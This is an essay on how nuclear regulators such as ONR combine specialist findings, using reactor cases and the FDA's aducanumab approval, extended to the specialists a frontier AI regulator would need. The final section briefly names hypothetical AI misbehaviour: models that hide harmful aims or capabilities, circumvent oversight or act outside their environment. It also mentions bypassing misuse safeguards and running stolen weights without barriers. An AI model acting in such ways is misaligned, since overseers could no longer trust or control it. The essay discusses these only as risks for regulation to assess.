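Good results from other specialists could not have made up for the problem. A fault studies specialist who finds that the core stays cool after a burst pipe has assumed that something will detect the leak and start the pumps. If one failure could disable both the main protection and its backup, that finding is no longer supported, and neither are many others. The lead inspector therefore has to recognise how much depends on the disputed point, because counting the satisfied specialists would give the wrong answer.

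The regulators announced an interim decision on the UK EPR and an American design before every problem was resolved, according to the regulator's account in the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Nuclear watchdog checks reactors for safety*. ONR and the Environment Agency had published a schedule of the issues the companies still had to resolve, and had received plans they found satisfactory. The UK EPR gained full design acceptance in 2012, when ONR judged the remaining design issues closed.

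Even then, ONR passed a long list of assessment findings to the future operator, each to be resolved by a set stage of the project. For example, EDF and Areva had claimed that after a long loss of power there would be "grace times" before anyone had to act. ONR required the operator to supply evidence for these times before loading fuel. By the same deadline, the operator also had to show how it would control the chain reaction after losing all alternating-current power.

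This is a sensible way to deal with information that nobody can have until there is a site and an operator. It carries a risk, because the operator will have spent billions of pounds on the plant by the deadline. ONR will still need to be as willing to refuse permission as it would have been at the start.

A similar problem arose with the protection systems of Holtec's SMR-300. By then, ONR could describe using two different systems as relevant good practice, and it pointed out that the difference would also help against a cyber attack designed to disable both. Holtec decided to move its backup to non-computerised equipment while it was still preparing its plan to answer ONR's observation. The earlier argument over the UK EPR may have shortened this one.

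### Hunterston B: permission with a time limit

Hunterston B, a Scottish nuclear power station operated by EDF, was a harder decision because its reactors were ageing. Their cores consisted of thousands of graphite bricks, which slowed the neutrons and formed the channels for the fuel and control rods. Graphite can crack after decades of radiation. In 2018, inspections of Reactor 3 found more cracks than the existing safety case allowed for, and EDF kept the reactor shut while it prepared a new case.

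The danger from cracked graphite bricks is that they could shift, especially in an earthquake, and distort the channels so that the control rods would not drop. To judge that danger, ONR needed to know how graphite cracks, how an earthquake would shake the building and core, whether the rods would still enter distorted channels, and what would happen to the fuel if some did not. A graphite specialist could estimate the number of cracks but could not tell from that number alone whether the reactor would shut down.

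In August 2019, ONR allowed Reactor 4 to restart for about four months. A year later it allowed both reactors to run for about six months each. Strictly, ONR limited how much energy each core could produce, because the graphite ages with exposure to radiation and not simply with time.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how several specialisms can determine such a limit. Let *N* be the percentage of bricks that have already cracked, *r* the fastest credible monthly increase in percentage points, and *L* the percentage at which the control rods would still be sure to work after a severe earthquake. The reactor can run for

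(*L* − *N*) / *r* months

before ONR needs new evidence. If 10% of the bricks have cracked, the figure could rise by two points a month and the limit is 18%, the answer is four months. The graphite specialist supplies *N* and *r*, while *L* depends heavily on the earthquake analysis. If a structural engineer would accept a limit of only 14%, the answer falls to two months, although nothing has changed in the graphite specialist's report.

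A time limit lets the regulator act on evidence that is good enough now but will not be later. The operator must shut down the reactor and inspect the core again, and the new crack count can be checked against the prediction. If cracks appear faster than expected, the specialists can revise the next limit before the reactor restarts. The margin must be large enough to cover one bad prediction, because nobody can count every crack while the reactor is running. EDF decided in 2020 to retire the station, and both reactors had shut down for good by January 2022.

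### Are the decisions proportionate?

Companies complain that ONR asks for too much. In early 2024, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset with two EPRs, said publicly that it had made about 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, including 35% more steel. In its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024), ONR replied that it did not recognise its requirements as the main reason for the extra steel and concrete, because French requirements were broadly similar. It accepted that British regulation had led to a small number of significant modifications by 2012. Later changes also reflected the Fukushima accident and experience from EPRs in Finland, France and China.

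The Times repeated the figure for design changes that September, and ONR (2024) responded that it had analysed in detail how the design had changed. It published the resulting review in October. EDF worked with ONR on the review, which helps because both had an interest in the answer. A count of design changes is a poor measure of regulation, since a decision to add one backup system may require hundreds of changes to cables, rooms and drawings. A mistake found at a French plant may require hundreds more that have nothing to do with British inspectors.

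The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which criticised the whole system in 2025, proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation that would act as a single decision-maker across the regulators and planning bodies. The commission would turn the findings of whole organisations into one decision, as a lead inspector does with the findings of specialists. There is some need for this. ONR worked closely with the environmental regulators on the SMR-300, but they reported separately, and ONR left environmental matters out of its conclusions because they lie outside its legal purposes. The disadvantage is that a commission would be even further from the technical evidence than a lead inspector is.

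ONR's procedures already allow lighter scrutiny. A lead inspector can take a submission for information only, release a minor hold point by email or rely on a single inspection instead of a full assessment. The difficulty may be persuading inspectors to use these options. An inspector who approves a dangerous change may have to defend the decision at a public inquiry, but one who asks for another six months of analysis seldom has to explain the request to anyone outside the project. Extra reviewers may make decisions more cautious still, because each of them can also be blamed. ONR began producing a shorter set of guides in 2026, which will simplify the work but will not change the incentive to be cautious.

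The Rolls-Royce SMR assessment will demand more of the lead inspector than Holtec's did. In June 2025, the government's nuclear company chose the design as its preferred option for Britain's first small reactors. ONR began Step 3 of the assessment in 2024 and expects to finish in December 2026. In this step, inspectors must examine the detailed safety case, so the lead will have to reach a conclusion on much of the kind of evidence that Holtec could leave for later.

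## Rules for combining specialist conclusions

ONR's guidance gives a lead inspector no formula for turning specialist findings into a recommendation. A more mechanical method would make a regulator's decisions easier to predict and less dependent on one person's judgement. Most methods are versions of four rules.

| Rule | When the regulator accepts a safety case |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every specialist is satisfied with their own part of the case |
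| Vote | A majority of a panel accepts the case |
| Calculated confidence | The probability that the case is right, worked out from the specialists' figures, passes a set threshold |
| Accountable integrator | A named person weighs the findings, judges the case adequate and gives reasons |

### When every specialist must be satisfied

Unanimity gives each specialist a veto. A regulator that uses this rule will refuse some sound cases and may still trust the cases it accepts too much, even though the rule looks like the most cautious one.

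Suppose that 21 specialists, one for each topic in the Holtec assessment, examine a sound safety case, and that each wrongly refuses sound work 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 21 accept the case is

0.98²¹ ≈ 0.65,

so the regulator refuses about 35% of sound cases. To bring that down to 5%, each specialist could make the mistake only about once in 400 cases.

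If the specialists tend to make the mistake on the same cases, perhaps because they all follow an over-strict guide, the regulator refuses a smaller share of sound cases, but at least 2%. If no two specialists ever make it on the same case, the regulator refuses 21 × 2% = 42% of sound cases.

The company can come back with more evidence after a refusal, so delay is much of the harm. Unanimity creates a harder problem because it gives nobody the authority to settle a trade-off. A control specialist might insist on a more sensitive trigger for the emergency pumps, while a mechanical engineer might refuse any design that has one. Someone has to decide which design leaves the lower overall risk, as the ALARP test requires.

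Now suppose that all 21 specialists are satisfied. Each is 95% confident in a claim that the safety case cannot do without. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34,

or 34%. The regulator has 21 favourable reports and, on these figures, should think it more likely than not that at least one necessary claim is false.

Without independence, the answer could be almost anything. Let *d* be each specialist's doubt, here 0.05, and *n* the number of claims. All the claims cannot be true more often than any one of them is, so the joint confidence is at most 1 − *d*, or 95%. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts, *nd*, so the joint confidence is at least 1 − *nd*. For 21 claims, that comes to 1 − 1.05 = −0.05. A probability cannot be negative, so the lower limit is zero:

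max(0, 1 − *nd*) ≤ joint confidence ≤ 1 − *d*.

Both limits are possible. Suppose there are 100 equally likely descriptions of the plant, only one of which is correct, and each specialist's claim is false in five of them. If all 21 claims are false in the same five descriptions, they are all true in the other 95. If the first 20 claims are false in separate sets of five, every description makes at least one claim false, so the 21 claims cannot all be true.

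### Why multiplying is usually wrong

Claims about the same reactor are rarely independent. For example, the three security reports on Holtec's SMR-300 all assume the same attackers. Overlapping doubts like these raise the joint confidence above 34%.

Other claims depend on the same condition in opposite ways. A rush of emergency water, for example, helps the core but strains the vessel. If the core and vessel specialists are unsure how much water will arrive, an amount that would make one of them right could make the other wrong. The probability that both are right may then be lower than the product of the probabilities they each gave.

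Multiplication does work if each figure already allows for the ones before it. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

A control and instrumentation specialist who says "95%, assuming that the fault analysis is right" has supplied the second factor, a conditional probability. Specialists often take another discipline's work as given without saying so, and the regulator then cannot tell whether a probability is conditional. ONR's specialists usually give a colour or a written conclusion instead of a probability, so there is nothing to multiply.

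A regulator that wanted 95% joint confidence, however the specialists' doubts were related, would have to limit each specialist's doubt to 0.05 ÷ 21, or about 0.24%. Each specialist would need to be about 99.76% confident, which few people could justify for a reactor that nobody has built.

Unanimity also protects less than a reader might expect from the number of signatures, because ONR's specialists mostly judge different claims. In *Collective Wisdom*, Christian List considers ten people who independently judge the same claim and are each right 60% of the time. They would all accept a true claim in only 0.6% of cases, but they would almost never all accept a false one, because any of them could block it. But if only the structural integrity inspector examines welds, and misses one bad weld in ten, then one in ten gets through however many other specialists have to approve the case.

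### When a panel votes

A majority vote avoids the veto and can be very accurate when people judge the same question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that under these conditions a majority is more likely to be right than any one member of the group. Three people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

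A regulator's specialists do not meet these conditions. There is little reason to expect a chemist to be right about a weld, so a vote among 21 specialists could let 20 people who know little about welds overrule the one who understands them.

A panel of generalists, each able to form some view of every topic, could still reject a sound case if its members voted only on the conclusion. Suppose that a case is sound only if 21 premises are all true, and that each member judges each premise correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Each member would recognise all 21 premises of a sound case as true only 34% of the time, and would otherwise vote against it. A larger panel would be more likely to reject the case by majority vote. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* shows more generally that voting only on the conclusion is good at stopping false claims and usually bad at accepting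 true ones.

The panel could vote on the premises instead of the conclusion, but the two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the fuel will stay cool only if the pumps start and the pipe holds, and three inspectors judge both points.

| | Will the pumps start? | Will the pipe hold? | Will the fuel stay cool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspector B | Yes | No | No |
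| Inspector C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel believes that the pumps will start, a majority believes that the pipe will hold, and a majority believes that the fuel will overheat. Together these conclusions are inconsistent, even though each inspector's own views are consistent. If the regulator refused the case, it could not tell the company which part to improve, because the panel had approved both the pumps and the pipe.

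Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces its modern study to work on courts by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. In the legal version, three judges decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

List and Philip Pettit, another philosopher, proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered groups that have to judge logically connected statements and looked for a procedure with three properties:

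- It works for every combination of individually consistent opinions.
- It gives everyone's opinion equal weight.
- It decides each statement only from people's opinions about that statement, and treats all the statements alike.

No procedure with all three properties can guarantee complete and consistent answers, so a group has to give something up. The simplest thing for a regulator to give up is equal weight, since it employs specialists because their opinions are not equally good on every subject.

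### Giving each premise to those who know it

List describes the "distributed premise-based procedure", which builds on his work with Pettit. The group first divides its conclusion into premises. It assigns each premise to the members who know most about it, and they vote only on that premise. The group then derives its conclusion by logic, without another vote. Nobody has to judge a subject outside their competence, and the conclusion always agrees with the premises.

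Fewer people judge each premise, so the specialists must be more accurate than the original group's members. The necessary improvement can be small. If 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split into two equal groups, each person must then be right about 64% of the time. The required accuracy rises with the number of premises and with the accuracy of the original members. If 52 people who are each right 75% of the time split into four equal groups, each must be right about 91% of the time.

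ONR usually has one lead author for each topic rather than a group that votes. If the case needs every premise to be true, List's procedure with one specialist per premise is the same as the unanimity rule, and the chance that all 21 judgements are right is still 34%. If three specialists, each right 95% of the time, voted on every premise, the majority would be right on any one premise about 99.3% of the time, and on all 21 about 86% of the time. But ONR would need 63 specialists for one assessment, and the calculation assumes that three people who trained in the same discipline and use the same guide make independent mistakes.

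The result can also depend on which specialist judges which question. In the example of the three inspectors, suppose the regulator asks B about the pumps and C about the pipe. Both say yes, so the regulator accepts the case, although each believes the fuel will overheat. If the regulator instead asks C about the pumps and B about the pipe, both say no, even though their opinions have not changed.

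Linked premises create a further difficulty. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that such procedures need an agenda that divides into premises and conclusions, and many agendas do not. In a reactor, the fault analysis determines how reliable the control software must be, but the software's behaviour also determines which faults the analysis should include, so each is a premise for the other. A human factors specialist also cannot say whether the operators will respond in time without knowing whether their instruments have failed, as the earlier calculation with shared instruments showed. List's method combines the answers correctly, but before it begins, someone has to discover that connection and put the right question to the right specialist.

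Voters may also have a reason to misreport their views. List takes an example from Jon Elster, a political theorist, about the French Constituent Assembly of 1789. Moderates wanted a stable regime and thought a second parliamentary chamber would provide it. Reactionaries agreed about the chamber's effect but did not want stability, and radicals wanted stability but expected the chamber to undermine it. Honest votes on whether stability was desirable and whether the chamber would provide it would have produced a second chamber that both reactionaries and radicals opposed. Either group could have prevented this by lying about one premise. An inspector who thinks a reactor is unsafe for a reason that belongs to another specialist's topic could be similarly tempted to rate their own topic worse than they believe it is.

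### When the regulator calculates confidence

The calculated-confidence rule replaces the vote with a calculation of the belief that a claim is true. The claim is accepted if the result passes a threshold set in advance (Nešić et al., 2021). Unlike unanimity and voting, the calculation can allow for dependence, but only if someone can estimate how strong the dependence is.

Most of the difficulty lies in that proviso. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows this by analysing a simple example, a protection system whose owner claims that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The owner supports the claim with two separate arguments, or "legs".

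The testing leg consists of 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the system really failed once in 1,000 demands, its chance of passing them all would be

(1 − 0.001)⁴⁶⁰² ≈ 0.01,

so a clean result appears to be strong evidence. But the testers need some means of telling a correct response from a wrong one, which software engineers call an oracle. If the oracle is faulty, the system may have failed without anyone noticing.

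The verification leg is a mathematical proof that the software does what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong, the proof may only show that the software reliably does the wrong thing. Engineers who misunderstand what the reactor needs could write the same mistake into both the specification and the oracle, even though the two legs look very different.

Littlewood and Wright built a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how evidence should change a person's beliefs when some of those beliefs are connected. In a favourable example, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together reduced it to 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4%, less than a third of the correct figure. The expert in this example put the chance that the specification and the oracle were both wrong at only 10%, lower than it would have been if the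 two had been independent.

The second leg helped much less when the expert expected the specification and the oracle to be wrong together. In another example, the expert gave each a 20% chance of being wrong, and a 10% chance that both were. Testing alone left a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the verification reduced it only to 6.2%, a drop of about a sixth. If the two errors had been independent, the chance of both would have been 4%. Littlewood and Wright's formula would then give a doubt of 6.6% after testing and 3.2% after both legs, so the verification would have roughly halved the doubt.

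When a safety case needs all its claims to be true, a shared assumption helps, because the chance that at least one claim is false is lower than if the same doubts were independent. But a shared assumption weakens a case that offers two arguments for the same claim, because the second argument is more likely to fail when the first does. A regulator that multiplied probabilities as if the doubts were independent could be too pessimistic in the first situation and too confident in the second.

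Littlewood and Wright also found that good news can reduce confidence. In one example, testing alone gave 99.96% confidence in the claim, and a successful verification then lowered it to 96.7%. This happened because the expert saw only about a 1% chance that the software was perfect, even if the specification was right. Imperfect software would almost certainly fail verification against a correct specification, but under the model's assumptions any software passes against a wrong one. A pass was therefore evidence that the specification was wrong, and it raised the probability of that from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

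This example may never arise in practice. Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for beliefs that would produce it, and acknowledge that some of those beliefs look unrealistic. They also made several pessimistic assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. They claim that the effect is possible, but take no position on how often real experts would encounter it. The finding that shared doubts weaken a second leg is better supported, because it appeared across many of their examples and agrees with ordinary reasoning about shared mistakes.

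The same results are a reason to distrust a threshold. The model has only two kinds of evidence but needs 12 numbers to describe the expert's beliefs, and nobody could measure most of those numbers. In one version, with the specification 80% likely to be right, the doubt was 0.02% if the oracle was always sound when the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle was always faulty in that case. A company could pass or fail almost any threshold between those figures depending on somebody's opinion about how the two faults are connected, and a company that knew the threshold would have a reason to prefer the opinion that let it pass.

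Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. Calculation is more useful for exploring that judgement than for replacing it. For example, an inspector can calculate how much a proof would add if the same team produced the specification and the oracle, before the company pays for the proof.

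### When an accountable integrator decides

ONR's practice most resembles the integrator rule. Under ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, a project inspector seeks advice from specialists, summarises their separate reports where necessary, and writes the report that supports a decision on a site licence. For Sizewell C, a new power station in Suffolk, ONR lists assessments of subjects including electrical engineering, external hazards, organisational capability and the legal requirements. A vote or sum could not sensibly combine conclusions on such different subjects.

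The rule suits ONR because its specialists' findings differ in weight and one finding can change the meaning of another. Shortfalls that are tolerable separately may be intolerable together, as in the diesel generator example, and a company may be able to correct a serious shortfall before it matters. ONR also has to defend its decisions in court or at an inquiry, and for that it needs a person who can explain the judgement, not just a tally of findings.

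ONR also requires some unanimity. Its enhanced process needs a favourable reply from every consultee, and a single fundamental shortfall is enough to stop a design. But a specialist cannot veto a lead inspector's recommendation.

The rule's weakness is that it depends heavily on the integrator, who can misunderstand a finding, give it too little weight or become too close to the company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced accusations of this kind after it approved a drug that its own statisticians had advised it to refuse.

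### The aducanumab decision

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Later analysis suggested that patients had benefited in Study 302 but not in Study 301.

The FDA's clinical reviewers and statisticians disagreed about how to interpret this. The clinical review, which ran to nearly 400 pages according to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*, treated Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug worked. Tristan Massie, the principal statistical reviewer, did not recommend approval. Two trials of the same design had given conflicting results, and the statisticians did not think the FDA could rely on the favourable one.

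In November 2020, the FDA consulted an outside advisory committee. No members voted in favour, ten voted against and one abstained, according to *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022), a critical account by a biostatistician.

Senior officials then considered accelerated approval instead, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate endpoint here was the reduction in amyloid plaque. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that most of the FDA's leaders supported accelerated approval at a meeting on 26 April 2021, including Patrizia Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's centre for drug evaluation. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, argued that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval.

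Cavazzoni's centre at the FDA approved the drug on 7 June, reasoning that less plaque should mean slower decline and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Peter Stein, who ran the office of new drugs, supported approval in a memo. BioPharma Dive quotes him describing patients as "desperate for treatments". That is outside a statistician's field, but someone weighing the whole decision may reasonably consider it.

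The officials who combined the specialists' conclusions had also changed the question. They asked whether removing plaque was likely to help patients, whereas the statisticians had considered whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline. One failed trial did not settle the officials' question. But RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the advisory committee had never discussed accelerated approval. Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, had told its members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy. The FDA therefore approved the drug on a different argument from the one on which the committee had advised.

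The FDA kept a good record of the disagreement. *Aduhelm's journey to approval was riddled with objections* (Becker's Hospital Review) notes that the agency's neurology office summarised the statisticians' objections in a memo dated the day of the approval. The agency published internal memos on 22 June, and *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm* (MM+M) quotes one that plainly acknowledges the statistical reviewer's recommendation. Outsiders could see who had disagreed and why the officials had overruled them, but only after the decision, when the advisory committee could no longer respond to the new argument.

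Three members of the committee resigned. Critics also questioned whether the people who combined the findings were independent of Biogen. Public Citizen (2020), a campaign group, had already complained that the FDA and the company wrote a briefing document for the committee together, and that Dunn supervised the review and probably also played a key part in the collaboration. The FDA completed an internal review of its dealings with Biogen, dated 30 May 2021, and the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) later published a staff report on the approval.

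Documents released by the House Oversight Committee list both Dunn and Massie among the FDA staff for the first meeting of a joint working group with Biogen in July 2019. Massie still opposed approval, so close contact alone does not explain the outcome. But Dunn's position was more sensitive because he oversaw the review that others would rely on. ONR's rule that inspectors should give no formal feedback on early drafts is meant to prevent a similar problem.

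Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. That left the disagreement between the clinicians and the statisticians without a direct test.

Under other rules, the same opinions could have led to a different decision. Requiring unanimity would have stopped the approval, since Collins and Massie both objected, and so would a vote of the advisory committee. A vote of the officials at the April meeting would have approved the drug, with a vote in favour from Richard Pazdur, who knew a great deal about accelerated approvals but specialised in cancer.

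## Which specialisms a frontier AI regulator would need

A regulator needs specialists before it can combine their conclusions, and governments have only begun to hire them for frontier AI. As of early December 2026, no public body in Britain, the European Union, the United States or Australia granted permission for a frontier model on the basis of a safety case, so a developer could release a model there without a regulator's approval.

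### The law in December 2026

The EU has the widest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, order corrective action and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It can also evaluate a model and ask the company to restrict the model's availability, according to the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a notice inviting bids for technical help. But a company does not need the AI Office's agreement before launching a model. The nearest equivalent to a safety case is the risk report that signatories of the EU's code of practice send to the AI Office around the time they release a model.

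Britain has fewer powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British regulation, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop a dangerous model. A British AI regulator would need most of these gaps filled to work as ONR does. Australia announced in November that it would legislate for a frontier AI regulator, with its AI Safety Institute supplying technical expertise. The government has not yet published a draft law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

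American federal policy still relies mainly on voluntary measures. Jonathan Tam reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that members of Congress have proposed compulsory audits and tests before release, but that none of these proposals has become law. OpenAI has asked for compulsory national rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still expects a strong federal law to be hard to pass after the November elections, because Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto.

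In November, California's Government Operations Agency proposed licensed verification organisations and a power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The proposals are not binding and would need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

### What the new laws ask of reviewers

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law in July 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". An audit firm with a few machine learning engineers might satisfy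 this wording, which does not mention biologists, security engineers or statisticians.

The auditor's report must list everyone who took part and describe their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it, so one named person answers for the result, as a lead inspector does at ONR. But the auditor's job is narrower. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *Show Your Work* that the audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and does not evaluate the model's capability or whether its misuse safeguards are adequate. An ONR inspector with the same remit could have confirmed that Holtec followed its own procedure when choosing its vessel steel, but would have had no reason to ask whether the steel was proven.

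Even a compliance audit needs several kinds of expertise. An Illinois developer's framework must cover how the company protects its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. It must also describe the company's internal governance. An auditor who does not understand one of these subjects can check that a document exists, but not whether the company does what the document describes.

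The state's own staff may see less than the auditors. Auditors can read unredacted material, sometimes only on the company's premises, while the developer only needs to send the state a redacted copy of the auditors' report.

California passed two related laws in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which a state agency will designate independent verification organisations with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to take the first steps. An early version of the bill would have required applicants to explain how they would deal with cyber attacks, weapons, malign persuasion and autonomous models, but the summary of the final law lists none of these subjects. According to the California Senate announcement, the agency will create requirements that ensure "appropriate expertise".

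From January 2029, the companion law will ban unregistered people from selling or conducting certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026). Most of the duties in the summary concern independence and honesty. These matter, but an independent auditor may still not recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol.

The EU's rules are similarly broad. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. They must have expertise in AI and be independent of the companies that provide the model. The AI Office has to decide which disciplines a particular evaluation needs.

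### How existing bodies divide the work

Most public bodies divide frontier AI mainly by the harm that a model might cause. The Commission's tender is the clearest example. It is worth €9.08 million and has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber offence;
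- loss of control over AI systems;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

The first four are also the risks that the EU's code of practice singles out. The cyber lot is worth €2 million, and the weapons and loss-of-control lots are worth €1.8 million each, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

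The contractors for these lots do similar work on different subjects. The European Commission asks them to hold workshops that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and to build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium on weapons. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it says it will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. This arrangement puts biologists and evaluators in the same team, but it could also leave the AI Office with contractors who each use a different statistical standard.

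The Commission divides its own recruits differently. It expects to offer about 40 contract posts in 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to enforce the AI Act. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI security, model safety, auditing, computing infrastructure and the social effects of AI. Only one of the ten covers experts in a particular risk, such as cyber attacks or loss of control. The advertisement does not give a number for each kind, so it is unclear whether the Commission will hire any biologists. Recruits will work with lawyers and policy staff in teams that each handle a case.

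The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, divides its research by both risk and method. Its 2025 research agenda listed work on cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and AI's influence on people. It also treated several methods as separate subjects, including misuse safeguards, ways to control an untrustworthy model and the science of evaluation.

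The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, concentrates on risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It buys some of its expertise from outside. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation in FAR.AI's consortium, reports that the centre had already given it a contract to develop biological evaluations.

Developers' lists of risks differ slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory tests by a qualified third party for cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He includes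 automated research because it could accelerate the other three risks. Neither Anthropic list includes manipulation.

### Starting from what developers claim

A regulator can identify the specialisms it needs by taking the claims on which a release depends and asking who has the expertise to tell whether each one is false. This works better than starting from a list of harms, because inspectors have to judge a safety argument. Developers publish many of these claims in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through.

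Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional misuse safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cyber security. Suppose the company claims that these barriers make a general release safe. Several people could find this false in different ways:

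- An expert in bypassing misuse safeguards might obtain a forbidden answer.
- A biologist might notice that a series of permitted answers adds up to a usable method.
- A threat modeller might identify a kind of attacker that the company had not considered.
- A security engineer might show that an intruder could copy the weights and run the model without the barriers.
- A specialist in organisations might discover that nobody reads the alerts at weekends.

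None of these people could reliably do the others' work. Applying the same test to other claims gives ten candidate specialisms. The list, comparisons and maturity ratings are interpretations that no regulator has adopted.

| Specialism | Question | Typical evidence | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Maturity of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who or what could cause serious harm, and by which steps? | Attack scenarios, past cases, expert workshops | Design basis threat; list of faults in fault studies | Low to moderate |
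| Chemical and biological misuse | Would the model help someone to make a weapon? | Knowledge tests, expert trials, experiments with novices | Sabotage analysis, loosely | Moderate |
| Cyber misuse | Could the model break into real systems, or help someone to? | Hacking exercises, simulated networks | Cyber security | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy and AI research capability | How much can the model do without people, including building better AI? | Long tasks, records of use inside the company | None close | Low to moderate |
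| Model behaviour and interpretability | Does the model have harmful aims or hide what it can do? | Behavioural tests, reasoning records, measurements inside the model | Fuel and core | Low |
| Evaluation design and statistics | Do the test results support the conclusion? | Raw results, scoring rules, test conditions | Probabilistic safety analysis | High in theory, uneven in use |
| Misuse safeguards and monitoring | Would the barriers stop a determined user? | Attempts to bypass them, alert records | Control and instrumentation | Moderate |
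| Containment and information security | Could someone steal the model, or could it act outside its permitted environment? | Network plans, permissions, intrusion tests | Physical and cyber security | High for thieves, low for the model itself |
| Human factors and organisation | Will people notice a problem and be able to act? | Drills, staffing, incident records, interviews | Human factors; management for safety | High elsewhere, little used in AI |
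| Persuasion | Could the model manipulate people on a large scale? | Controlled experiments, records of use | Radiological protection, loosely | Moderate for small effects, low for social harm |

Like ONR's topics, these candidate specialisms are of several kinds, as some concern a harm, some a method, and others a barrier or an organisation.

### Threats and dangerous capabilities

Threat modelling has to come first because it determines what the other specialists look for. A dispute over Opus 4.8 shows how much can depend on it. Anthropic changed its description of the danger from novel biological and chemical weapons from a model that could significantly help attackers to one that could replace scarce, world-leading human experts. Anthropic's system card calls the change a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* argues that it narrows and weakens the description,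 because it assumes that a lack of top experts is the only obstacle that matters.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group has a 30% chance of completing each one if it has completed those before. Its chance of success is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

If a model raises the chance to 60% on two practical steps, such as buying equipment and correcting failed experiments, the result is

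0.6² × 0.3² ≈ 3.2%.

With these invented figures, the attack is four times as likely to succeed, even though the model has not replaced any leading scientists. Anthropic may have good reasons to think that expertise is the real obstacle, but a biologist who only marked the model's answers could not settle whether it is. The regulator would need somebody who studies how attacks succeed and fail, preferably with access to secret intelligence.

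Britain's government sets the design basis threat that nuclear sites must defend against, whereas AI developers largely write their own. The European Commission's workshops may give the AI Office a version that is independent of developers.

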